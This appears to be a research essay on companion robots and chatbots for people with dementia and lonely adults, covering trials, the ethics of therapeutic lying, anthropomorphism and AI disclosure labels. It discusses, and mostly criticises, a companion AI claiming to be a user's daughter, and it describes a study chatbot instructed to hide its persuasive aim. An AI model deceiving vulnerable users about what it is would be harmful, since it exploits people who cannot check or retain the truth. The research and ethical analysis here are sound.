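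Delusions increased in the NAO group, from an average of 0.8 to 2.1 on an item scored out of 12, while they fell slightly with ordinary therapy. Valentí Soler and colleagues do not report what the delusions were about, so the increase does not show that a talking humanoid confused people. The delusions could have been about stolen purses or absent husbands. The difference between NAO and PARO on this item was not statistically significant.

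The increase may also be a fluke. The researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for this, and acknowledge that some of their significant results may be false positives. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The researchers also assigned therapies to whole living units, with only three units for each therapy, so a flu outbreak or staff change in one unit could have looked like an effect of the robot.

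The results with the dog don't show whether being alive matters. They differed reliably from the results with PARO on only two symptoms, disinhibition and disturbed nights. One difference favoured the dog and the other favoured PARO, and both could be due to chance too. The trial never used the dog and NAO in the same phase, so it didn't directly compare an animal with a humanoid. A separate group of 20 day-care patients became less irritable after sessions with NAO, but there was no control group.

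### What the residents believed

Neither trial measured whether participants thought the robot was alive. Moyle and colleagues recorded how much residents talked, but asking PARO whether it is hungry and asking where its switch is would both count as talking. The Madrid trial measured cognition, apathy, other symptoms and quality of life. Neither trial can therefore show whether residents who knew they were holding a robot benefited less.

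Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that robots help people with dementia because of the illusions they create. If so, telling a resident the truth might remove the benefit. But if people who know the truth benefit just as much, as Harry's enjoyment suggests some can, a care home could be open about its robots without residents losing much.

Researchers could test whether a robot seal improves mood equally in residents who think it is alive and those who don't. After a session, they could ask each resident whether the seal was alive, and ask the same about a real dog and a cushion to catch anyone who says yes to everything. Some people with severe dementia would not be able to answer, and the researchers would need to report how many.

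The trials also did not measure retention. Dora's session and the changing beliefs that caregivers describe make it plausible that people with dementia forget within an hour that a robot is a robot, but how many do so, and how quickly, is unknown. In a proper test, researchers would tell residents that the seal is a robot, check that they understood, and ask them again after ten minutes, an hour and a day. For now, the idea that dementia mainly causes a failure of retention rests on clinicians' general knowledge of memory and a few anecdotes about robots.

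Sensory loss may add to the problems with memory and reasoning. Among participants in the Queensland trial whose senses were recorded, about 86 percent had some sensory deficit, a category that included poor sight, hearing and touch. A woman who can't see PARO clearly may take it for an animal even if her memory is fairly good, and would need brighter light or a chance to feel the hard parts under its fur. The time of day may matter too, since the researchers held every session in the afternoon, when agitation is commonly highest.

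### Robots that hold a conversation

There is even less evidence about machines that converse fluently. In *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, Chan, Ng and Liu (2026) found 40 studies, published up to March 2026, involving people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, or their caregivers. Eight were randomised trials. Twenty-four studies tested social robots and 12 tested text chatbots, most of which were intended for caregivers. Only eight studies, all published since 2024, used language models or other generative AI.

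Some of the randomised trials found benefits. In one with 66 participants, people who used a social robot called PIO gained 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test, while the control group hardly changed. In another, with 103 nursing-home residents, a companion robot called Kabochan reduced the distress that residents' symptoms caused their caregivers, and the symptoms returned when researchers took the robot away. In other trials, robots did no better than usual care.

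Chan and colleagues point out that no large enough trial has yet compared language-model systems with usual care. Their review covers cognition, emotional well-being, caregivers' health and how well the systems worked, but not whether participants knew they were talking to a machine.

Recent projects do little to fill this gap. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, evaluated a robot with a language model in a geriatric care institution, but they mainly studied whether people could and would use it. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AI-CONECT*, describe a chatbot that replaces the human interviewers in a programme of stimulating conversations. The original trial of that programme involved people with mild cognitive impairment, which is less severe than dementia. *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice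 Assistant (GRACE)* reports a test of a voice assistant for preventing dementia, but the 21 participants were healthy older adults who used the assistant for 10 to 15 minutes in a laboratory.

Results from robot pets may not carry over to talking robots, because the likely mistakes are different. A resident who takes a robot cat for a real one may worry that it is hungry or needs to go out. One who takes a talking robot for a person may expect it to remember a promise, keep a secret or come to lunch. A talking robot can also make explicit false statements about itself, while a robot cat only makes sounds that are open to interpretation.

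Abdollahi and colleagues tested Ryan, a talking robot with an animated female face, on ten people with mild dementia. According to Wang and colleagues, Ryan's lines included a remark about feeling hungry. One participant wanted to take the robot out to dinner, "but she wasn't hungry. Maybe next time." The participant may have been joking, but a robot that talks about its appetite makes it harder for someone with a poor memory to keep track of what it is.

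Better technology may make this harder still. In the studies reviewed by Chan and colleagues, speech recognition failure was the most consistently reported technical problem, and such failures can remind people that they are talking to a machine. Chan and colleagues also report that systems built on language models increased conversation length 18-fold. A resident who is told at the start that the speaker is a computer has more time to forget it in a longer conversation.

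The only voice-based chatbot in the review worked by telephone. Someone who forgets that a caller is a machine can rely only on what she hears, whereas Dora discovered that her cat was a robot by feeling its ears.

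## Telling the truth to a person who may not retain it

When a resident forgets that her cat is a robot and worries about feeding it, a care worker can explain again, say nothing, or pretend to feed it. Philosophers disagree about whether care homes should offer such robots at all, and people who work in dementia care disagree about when, if ever, staff may lie to residents.

### Is a comforting mistake a harm?

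Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, attacked the idea of giving robot pets to lonely older people. The argument has four premises:

- A robot pet has no feelings or experiences, only behaviour that imitates them.
- Most of the benefit of owning one depends on taking it for a real animal, consciously or unconsciously.
- Love or grief does a person good only if it has a suitable object, and a machine is not one.
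- People owe it to themselves to see the world accurately, although this duty is weak.

Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to design and make robot pets insofar as they rely on or encourage users' delusions about what the robots are. On this view, Viviane, who believed her robot cat was alive and invited it to sleep in her bed, was not really better off for having it.

Studies of residents can test only the premise about benefits. If residents who know that the cat is a robot gain as much from it as those who don't, the benefit does not depend on the mistake. Harry enjoyed a cat he seemed to recognise as artificial, which is slight evidence against Sparrow. But the word "unconsciously" makes the premise hard to refute, because a resident who enjoys the robot while calling it a machine might still be deluded without knowing it. Defenders of the argument need to explain how an unconscious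 mistake could be detected.

The moral premises are open to dispute, though observation can't settle them. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, point out that people value many unequal relationships, including those with animals and even objects such as wedding rings. Sparrow could answer that a dog at least feels something, and that a widow who treasures her ring is really treasuring her husband.

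The duty to see the world accurately is also hard to apply to someone whose illness prevents it. In a later paper, *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow accepts that spontaneous responses to a robot may be virtuous in the rare case where someone could be forgiven for mistaking it for a real animal or person. Dementia seems to be such a case. This excuses the resident, but not the company that made the cat or the staff who passed it off as real.

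The computer scientists Amanda and Noel Sharkey rely less on duties to oneself. As Wang and colleagues summarise their position, creating the illusion of a mind in a robot is deceptive because robots have no thoughts or experiences. They focus on the person who forms the false belief, so a robot can deceive her even if nobody meant it to. Whether the deception is wrong then depends largely on its consequences. One possible consequence, which researchers could test, is that families visit a grandmother less because she has a robot for company.

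### Three replies

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, define deception more narrowly. For them, a robot deceives only if its design misleads someone into believing that it is a real human or animal, and only if somebody intended this. They also hold that PARO can comfort people without any such belief. No experiment can prove their definition, but a trial could test the claim about comfort, which is the one Sparrow denies.

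Even this narrow definition covers some of what happens in care homes. In *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues describe staff who gently tossed robot cats into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to be seeking contact. Whatever the manufacturer intended, these staff meant the cat to seem alive. Sorell and Draper's earlier ethical framework, *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), prioritizes autonomy, but it deals with older people with mental capacity, so it offers little help with residents who lack it.

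The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that the user, the robot and the setting create any deception together. He assumes that users take an active part, as an audience does in a magic show, and that the right question is whether the resulting relationship is good for the person. A care worker in the study by Redmalm and colleagues described asking residents whether they had fed their robot that day. Such observations can show who contributes what to the performance, but not whether taking part makes it acceptable. Unlike an audience, which knows that it is watching a show and can go home afterwards, a resident who has forgotten the introduction can't step outside the performance. The staff and the manufacturer therefore bear more of the responsibility in her case.

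The simplest reply is that many residents enjoy a robot they know to be artificial. This assumes that they do know, and that their pleasure doesn't come from moments when they forget. Both assumptions can be tested, but the trials of PARO and NAO did not measure what residents believed.

### What dementia care says about lies

Official rules on lying to people with dementia are stricter than ordinary practice. According to the Institute of Public Health in Ireland's *Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland*, lying to patients is never acceptable under codes of ethics and practice. Yet health professionals, unpaid carers and people with dementia accept it in certain circumstances. Swedish guidelines are strict about telling residents the truth about a robot's capabilities, on grounds of autonomy and equality. Redmalm and colleagues also cite British surveys in which 69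 percent of psychiatrists who saw people with dementia had lied to them, and only 1.8 percent of care-home staff said they never lied.

The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, tried to give carers more useful guidance than a ban on lying. Its inquiry panel of 21 people, two of whom had dementia, met between 2014 and 2016. *What is Truth?*, by Kirtley and Williamson, lists the panel's five kinds of response from most to least truthful: telling the whole truth, looking for another meaning in what the person says, distracting them, going along with their belief, and lying.

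The panel advises starting as close to the whole truth as possible and moving away from it only when the truth would cause unnecessary distress. Some distress may be necessary, because wellbeing includes coping with sadness. Kirtley and Williamson define a lie as a blatant untruth that the carer initiates, and they would allow one only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm. Going along with something the person already believes is easier to justify, but they still say carers should use untruths as they would psychotropic drugs, cautiously and only after trying other approaches.

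Care workers can often avoid lying by looking for another meaning in what a person says. A woman who asks for her dead mother may be frightened or want company. A care worker can ask her what her mother was like, which responds to the feeling without claiming that the mother is alive. Redmalm and colleagues cite a 2025 hospital study by Pilnick and colleagues in which staff managed distress by finding common ground of this kind, or by turning the conversation to another aspect of reality.

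Robots are hard to reconcile with this advice. Kirtley and Williamson tell homes to avoid "environmental lies", such as a painted shop front that residents may take for a shop. A robot cat that staff present as real looks much the same. Redmalm and colleagues note that the foundation is sceptical of robot animals because they can't follow a resident's lead and instead impose a false reality on her.

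A lie about a robot cat is harder to defend as a last resort than a lie to a widow about her husband's death. Nobody can undo the death, so a carer who wants to spare the widow has few options. The robot cat is there only because someone bought it, and if the truth about it upsets a resident, staff can take it away or give her something else to hold.

### Repeating a fact that she forgets

Redmalm and colleagues conducted 93 interviews with staff at 13 nursing homes, and about two thirds covered robots. Only a few care workers said they consistently explained what the robots were. One of them said staff might have to introduce the same cat several times a day. Another assistant nurse called repeated explanations "cruel" and compared them to sitting in a cinema beside someone who insists on explaining the special effects.

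The main reason to tell a resident that something, such as a robotic cat, is a machine is that she can use the information. If she forgets within five minutes, she can't use it for longer than that. If it upsets her, it may upset her just as much the next time, because it is news to her again. A duty to inform can't reasonably require six explanations in an afternoon when each could shock her and she might still think by supper that the cat was alive.

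But staff shouldn't assume that the truth will hurt. Many residents might not mind and would keep stroking the cat. Kirtley and Williamson suggest judging by how the person has reacted before. If the truth caused only mild confusion, it is worth trying again in a similar situation. If it made things considerably worse, carers should wait some time before trying again, since the person's memory or perception may change. Experienced staff in the Swedish homes also recognised when a resident was having a good day and could be told the truth.

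How often to repeat the disclosure should also depend on what the resident might do without it. A resident who is content with her robot cat loses little by thinking it is alive, but one who is about to give her bank details to a friendly voice needs to know at that moment that the voice is a machine's. If she can't remember this even that long, telling her again won't protect her, and someone needs to prevent the payment another way.

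Staff who stop volunteering that the cat isn't alive should still be ready to answer questions about it. A resident who sincerely asks whether it is alive wants to know, and staff can answer her honestly even though she may forget what they said.

### What relatives and care workers may decide

It makes sense to inform a relative or care worker as well. A son who knows that his mother's evening companion is a program can check the advice it gives her and find out what happens to the things she tells it. There is still a duty to tell her, because his knowing doesn't mean that she knows.

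Whether a carer may tell a person an untruth depends first on her mental capacity. Kirtley and Williamson say that if she can make a particular decision, carers must respect it and may not use untruths to change her mind. If she can't, an untruth has to serve her best interests, and carers should agree on it with key relatives and colleagues after exploring other options. An advance statement of her wishes can guide them, as can an attorney she appointed while she still could.

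Redmalm and colleagues describe Jongsma and Schweda's proposal to ask what the person would have chosen before she became ill. A retired judge who hated being humoured would probably want the truth, even if it made her less comfortable. But people change, and Kirtley and Williamson suggest also asking them in advance how flexible they want their carers to be.

*Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Mr Lee, a resident with advanced dementia and no family to speak for him. A care aide noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when other residents used a wheeled robot called Lovot, and she argued for including him in the study. Staff then watched for signs such as turning away. This is a good way to find out whether he wanted to take part, but it doesn't show whether he knew Lovot was a machine.

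Relatives and staff also have their own interests. A lie can save time on a busy shift, and a daughter who feels guilty about visiting rarely may want to believe that the companion is enough. A care worker also has to be present to explain what the companion is. Hung and colleagues found that after their project ended, one home had left residents unsupervised with PARO. They note that people with dementia may need reminding that a robot is a machine, and in that home there may have been nobody there to remind them.

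### "Are you my daughter?"

Suppose Margaret, who is 84 and has dementia, talks most evenings to a companion program with a woman's voice. One evening she asks it, "Are you my daughter?" Her daughter Helen lives two hours away. *Older adults, carebots and deceit*, an article from Santa Clara University, raises the similar problem of how a care robot should respond when someone asks when her long-dead parents will visit. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) considers whether such robots should tell white lies to limit distress.

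The program could reply, "No. I am an AI system. Your daughter is not here." This is true and clear, but it reminds Margaret that Helen is absent and then leaves her alone with the thought.

A gentler true answer would be, "No, I'm a computer program. Would you like to ring Helen?" The program should offer this only if it can place the call. The "no" comes first in case Margaret loses track of a longer sentence. Replying only to the emotion, such as "You must be missing her", would work for many questions but not for this one, because Margaret has asked who is speaking, and a warm voice that avoids the question may sound even more like Helen.

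The program could also say, "Yes, Mum, it's me." This might soothe Margaret immediately, and in Kirtley and Williamson's terms it might count as going along with her and not as a lie, because she brought up the idea. But the program's voice and its nightly chats may well have given her the idea. Margaret might then tell the program things meant only for Helen, or wait up for Helen. When the real Helen arrives on Sunday, Margaret may not understand why Helen knows nothing about their conversations.

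A care worker who plays along can watch Margaret's face and change course. She also knows Margaret and can tell Helen what was said. A company that programs "Yes, Mum" as a standard reply writes it for thousands of people it has never met, many of whom don't have dementia. It can't have tried other approaches with each of them or consulted their families, so the default should be to tell the truth gently.

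The right course is less clear if Helen is her mother's attorney and asks the company to make the program say yes, because the truth leaves Margaret in tears every evening. Helen and the care home should first try a voice that sounds less like Helen's, use the program only for music, or stop using it. Letting the program say yes becomes a serious option only if all of these make Margaret more distressed, which is probably rare.

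A robot cat raises a milder problem, because it doesn't make statements. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes deception about the outside world, about capacities a robot only appears to have, and about capacities it hides. A purr that suggests contentment is deception about an apparent capacity, while a false promise that Helen is coming at four is deception about the outside world. Answering "Yes, Mum" misleads Margaret about both the machine and her daughter.

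A robot cat can leave someone with a false belief even though it says nothing about itself. Redmalm and colleagues met a woman who kept food and water for one that staff had permanently switched off. But a nurse can tell her what the cat is, and the cat won't contradict the nurse. If the nurse tells Margaret that the voice is a computer and the voice says it is Helen, Margaret has to decide which to believe, and she may well believe the voice because it calls her Mum.

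## Attributing a mind to a known machine, and what loneliness adds

Unlike Margaret, most adults who use a companion chatbot know what they are talking to, because they installed the app themselves. They may still credit it with thoughts and feelings. According to an influential theory, lonely people are especially prone to this. The evidence for the theory is mixed, and it concerns mind attribution. Researchers have barely studied whether lonely people are also worse at telling AI from human.

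### What a brief encounter does

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises earlier research finding that adults generally attribute moderate agency and little experience to AI systems. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found much the same with 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, though not above adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

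The Live Science headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* overstates the study it describes. In that study of 300 Americans, 67 percent attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, which is much weaker than believing that it is conscious.

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone ran four experiments to test whether people attribute more of a mind to chatbots after brief exposure to them. One of the researchers describes the experiments in QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Some participants read short examples of replies from models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, while others chatted with a model themselves. This exposure raised participants' ratings of the chatbots' agency and, in some cases, of their capacity for experience. People who had used chatbots more before the study also attributed more mind to them.

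Reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. The researchers think this is because many participants who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, and so never saw the model being funny or inventive.

A higher rating for agency may be reasonable, since someone who has just read a good story by a chatbot has learned something true about what it can do. A few sample replies seem a weaker reason for a higher rating for experience, since a model can write about pain whether or not it feels any.

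How others describe a model can also affect whether people attribute a mind to it. Chen and colleagues showed 470 adults short videos about language models, and those who saw the models presented as companions credited them with more mental capacities. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of this research, found that presenting the models as machines or tools changed people's attitudes but not their beliefs about mental capacities. It may therefore be easier to persuade people that a model has a mind than to persuade them that it doesn't. However, Stone found no effect from news stories that described ChatGPT in either human-like or computational terms.

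### Three reasons to see a mind

In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed the best-known explanation of anthropomorphism, a three-factor theory that starts with what people already know. People know much more about being human than about being a dog or a computer, so they reason about an unfamiliar thing by analogy with themselves and correct the analogy as they learn more about it.

The second factor is the need to predict and explain. A man whose laptop crashes at random may call it stubborn, which gives him some idea of what to expect. The third factor, which the theory calls sociality, is the need for company. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* explains that someone who attributes human qualities to a thing creates a possible source of connection, so people who lack connection would be expected to do this more.

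The theory predicts that people will anthropomorphize chatbots a lot, because chatbots use human language, give replies that nobody can fully predict and are available at any hour. Only the third factor is specific to lonely people.

### Alarm clocks, pets and angels

Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo tested the third factor in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). In the first of three studies, chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. This was only a correlation, so in the other two studies they tried to make people feel lonely.

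Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* describes one experiment in which students watched a film clip and tried to empathise with the main character. One group saw *Cast Away*, about a man stranded on an island, another saw the thriller *The Silence of the Lambs*, and a third saw a sports comedy. The students then chose three words to describe a pet they knew well. Those who had watched *Cast Away* were more likely than either other group to choose words such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic". The researchers included the thriller to check whether any unpleasant feeling would have the same effect, and found that fear did not.

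In the other experiment, participants filled in a personality questionnaire and received a fake computer-generated prediction of their future. Those told they would end up lonely reported stronger belief in God, ghosts, angels and other supernatural agents than those told they would have lasting relationships.

Neither experiment that induced loneliness involved a machine. Believing in angels is also quite different from thinking that a chatbot has feelings, though the theory treats both as ways of finding company.

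In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci later repeated the gadget study with 178 people and added an experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, some participants listed six traits of a person they were close to and trusted, imagined being with that person and wrote a few sentences about it. The others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the bedside table.

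Lonelier participants again gave the gadgets more human traits. Participants who had thought about someone close to them gave the gadgets fewer human traits than those who had thought about an acquaintance. The acquaintance group is a good control because both groups had been thinking about people. Attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness and rejection, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

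In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger sample of 885 Americans and found weak or no support for the link with loneliness. The study was a Registered Report, in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data, so the researchers could not choose their analysis to suit the results. People did anthropomorphise gadgets less when they felt more in control of them, which fits the theory's second factor.

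With 885 people, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is about ±0.07, compared with about ±0.15 for 178. On size alone, the later study should count for more. But *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* acknowledges that participants' very low ratings of the gadgets' human qualities complicate the result. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no mind, there is little room for lonely people's ratings to differ from other people's. The different measures of anthropomorphism also correlated only weakly, which suggests that they may not measure the same thing.

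The study did not retest the experiments that made people lonely. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, notes that later attempts to repeat those experiments had produced mixed results. Some evidence points in the opposite direction. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others saw robots as more human.

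Results with alarm clocks may not apply to chatbots. *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis by Jacobs, found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, but not more agency, and that this link depended on how much people had already used such models. The difference between experience and agency is plausible, since someone looking for company presumably wants a companion that can care about her rather than one that is good at planning.

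### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the most informative trial with a real companion chatbot. The researchers recruited 183 adults online, with an average age of 34, and randomly assigned them to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day, and the other played word games such as Wordle for the same time. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished (78 with Replika and 77 with the games) did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

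The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, in social health (such as a sense of belonging and satisfaction with relationships) or in how much they thought the task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 in the games group), but the difference was gone by day 21. With groups of this size, the trial had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect on loneliness.

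Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself". They asked the other group the same about the word games. They then combined the scales for agency, experience, consciousness and human likeness into one anthropomorphism score. The table gives the correlations, averaged over the three weeks.

| Correlation | Replika | Word games |
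|---|---|---|
| Loneliness on day 1 and anthropomorphism | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Desire for connection on day 1 and anthropomorphism | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Anthropomorphism and size of reported social impact | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Guingrich and Graziano found that wanting company predicted whether people saw a mind in Replika, but loneliness did not. They measured the desire for company with three statements, such as "I want or need company right now". A person can be lonely without feeling this, since long-term loneliness can make people distrustful and less willing to seek others out. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that earlier experiments may have induced something closer to a desire for company than to loneliness. This would help explain the conflicting results, though they proposed it partly to make sense of their own data. They also combined agency and experience into one score, so they could have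 missed a link between loneliness and experience alone, like the one Jacobs found.

They also argue that anthropomorphism explains how the chatbot affects people's social lives. In their analysis, a one-point increase in the desire for connection went with a 0.54-point increase in anthropomorphism, and each point of anthropomorphism went with a 0.30-point increase in reported social impact. Multiplying the two gives 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29 between desire for connection and social impact.

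The second step in this chain, from anthropomorphism to impact, is doubtful. Among people who played word games, each additional point of anthropomorphism went with a 0.31-point increase in reported impact, almost exactly the same as among chatbot users. Word games probably don't affect family relationships by seeming to have a mind. It is more likely that some people give higher answers to all such questions. Participants also rated anthropomorphism and impact in the same surveys, so the analysis can't show which came first.

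The reported impact was also mostly good. People who anthropomorphised Replika more said it had helped their relationships more, but they did not score differently on a separate measure of social health. These answers alone give little reason to worry, although Guingrich and Graziano say their findings may be cause for concern.

In the trial, Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of the Replika users as vulnerable, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, social health and neuroticism. These users reported no more social impact than the other 47. Replika also did not prove hard to give up. Among those who answered a survey four weeks later, 22 percent were still using it, while 62 percent were still playing the word games.

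But these participants used a chatbot because a researcher paid them to. A widow who finds Replika on her own and talks to it for two hours every night may respond very differently.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026) studied people who used chatbots by choice, surveying 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for company at a later one, and those who used them more for company tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later.

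A second measure, of how socially connected people felt in general, gave a different result. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Dunn's explanation is that this measure reflects a more stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change.

The timing makes it somewhat more plausible that chatbot use increases isolation, but does not prove it. A man whose marriage is ending might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel most isolated in July, when his wife moves out. The survey would record chatbot use followed by isolation, even if the chatbot had made no difference or had helped a little.

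Experiments avoid this problem, and so far they suggest that chatbots neither help nor harm much. In one experiment the association describes, students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student they didn't know, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. Guingrich and Graziano summarise a four-week experiment with 981 people. Loneliness fell very slightly among people who used ChatGPT daily, but those who spent more time on it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. That experiment had no group without a chatbot, and lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer.

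Attachment can also grow without much change in loneliness. In another trial they describe, 89 people who were encouraged to use a chatbot socially for five weeks became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

### Do users believe it, or are they pretending?

Someone who says that her chatbot missed her may not mean it literally. In "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" (2026), the philosopher Tom Roberts argues that people often treat chatbots as fictional characters. They imagine that the chatbot has thoughts and experiences, much as they do with a character in a novel, except that the chatbot replies. The paper is a work of philosophy and did not test users, although Neuroscience News' summary, *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, presents it as a study that shows why chatbots are popular.

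Roberts' main evidence is how casually people treat chatbots outside the conversation. They confide in a chatbot as a friend, then wipe its memory or switch it off without much guilt, and they generally don't worry that it is bored while they are away. An earlier paper, *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024), considers what users imagine the chatbot doing when they are not looking at it. On this view, a woman who says her chatbot spent the afternoon gardening is adding to a story.

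Participants in the Replika trial gave human qualities even to the word games, though probably few of them thought a crossword had a mind. Some of the agreement with statements about Replika's consciousness may have been just as playful.

The exposure experiments are harder to explain as make-believe. If people were joining in a story, taking part in a conversation should raise their ratings more than reading someone else's, yet reading sometimes had the larger effect. It seems more likely that people were updating their opinion of what the technology can do. Both accounts could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times.

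Questionnaire ratings can't separate pretence from belief, because a user can keep pretending while she answers. It would help to ask her whether the chatbot really missed her or only did so as part of the pretence, but she may be embarrassed to admit that she believes it really did. A better test would attach a real consequence to her answer.

To test whether a user believes that her chatbot can suffer or is only pretending to believe it, researchers could tell her that they will insult a copy of it for an hour to check its filters, then delete the copy. Her own chatbot will remember nothing, and she can stop the insults by giving up £5 of her fee. She has good reason to pay if she believes that the chatbot can suffer, but little if she is pretending, because the insults are not part of the story she acts out with her own chatbot. Deleting her own chatbot would be a worse test, because she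 might pay to keep something she enjoys.

Some people might pay because they find any cruelty distasteful, so the researchers should make a similar offer about a character who plainly can't suffer. For example, users could pay to stop a writer from composing and then burning a cruel scene about their favourite fictional detective. Only those who would pay more for the chatbot than for the detective would be showing signs of believing that the chatbot can suffer.

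Users who only pretend that a chatbot has a mind can still be harmed by their attachment to it. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that treating chatbots as fiction does not settle concerns about emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. People cry at films they know are invented, and the widow who stayed at home for her chatbot's sake may have known it had no mind but been unable to bear picturing it waiting. If so, she had no false belief to correct, and needed help with that feeling or with whatever made the week at her sister's unappealing.

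### Are lonely people worse at detection?

Nobody seems to have measured whether lonely people are worse at telling a chatbot from a person. The studies of loneliness measured mind attribution, attachment and chatbot use, in participants who already knew they were dealing with a gadget or a program. A person could score high on all three and still be excellent at spotting a machine.

The closest evidence concerns faces. In *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy*, Powers, Worsham and colleagues (2014) blended photographs of human faces with dolls and statues in nine steps, from entirely artificial to entirely human. In their first study, 29 students judged whether each of 90 faces was animate. On average, they began to see faces consistently as animate at about 69 percent human. Students with a stronger need to belong tended to reach this point at a lower percentage (r = −0.37),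 but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.65 to −0.01, so the link could be strong or close to zero.

The second study used the false-prediction method with 42 students. Those told they would have lonely lives began to see faces as alive at 66 percent human, compared with 73 percent for those told they would have lasting relationships. The difference is large for an experiment of this kind (d = 0.83), but the sample was small, and all the students were between 18 and 21.

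Even if the result is right, it does not show that lonely people are worse at telling the living from the artificial, because there is no correct answer to whether a face that is 70 percent human and 30 percent doll is alive. The students who felt disconnected needed less evidence before they said "alive". This is a response bias, which d' separates from the ability to tell the two apart.

A similar bias might affect how people detect AI in conversation. A lonely judge could have the same sensitivity (d') as a judge who isn't lonely but mistake more machines for people because they are more inclined to see a person.

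Other evidence suggests that loneliness could help people detect AI. Powers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt disconnected were more sensitive to emotional tone of voice. Herrmann and Cui found that people who were better at recognising emotion in speech were also better at recognising AI voices, so lonely people might have an advantage on the telephone. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* notes that loneliness also goes with distrust and alertness to social threats, which could make a lonely person quicker to suspect that a caller is not real. It is unclear which of these effects would be strongest.

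It would be fairly easy to test whether lonelier people are worse at telling machines from humans, and whether they attribute more of a mind to a known machine. Researchers could measure participants' loneliness and desire for connection, then have them judge whether each of a series of chat partners was human or a machine. The machines should have no persona, since almost everyone does badly at detecting a machine with a good one. About 200 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between loneliness and d', a measure of how well people tell the two apart, provided each judged enough conversations to give a reasonably stable score. Researchers should ask what each machine could think or feel only after revealing which partners were machines, so that participants don't answer about a machine they believe is a person.

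If lonely people turned out to be more inclined than others to guess that they are talking to a human, a notice at the start of a conversation would prevent more mistakes among them than among other people. Replika users would still learn nothing new from it, because they already know they are talking to an AI.

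## What labels and reminders do during a conversation

A notice such as "You are talking to an AI" helps only if the product shows it and the user notices, understands, believes, remembers and acts on it. If each of these six steps worked for 90 percent of the people who reached it, only 53 percent (0.9⁶) would complete them all. Most experiments measure one or two of the steps, usually in healthy adults.

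### From the screen to a decision

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label that was hard to miss (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. One group saw no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

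Afterwards, 97.8 percent of those who had seen only the label remembered it. But 29.5 percent of the group without a label also remembered seeing one, so a few people in the labelled group may have missed it and said yes anyway. If they did so at the same rate, the share who really noticed the label, p, follows from

p + 0.295 × (1 − p) = 0.978

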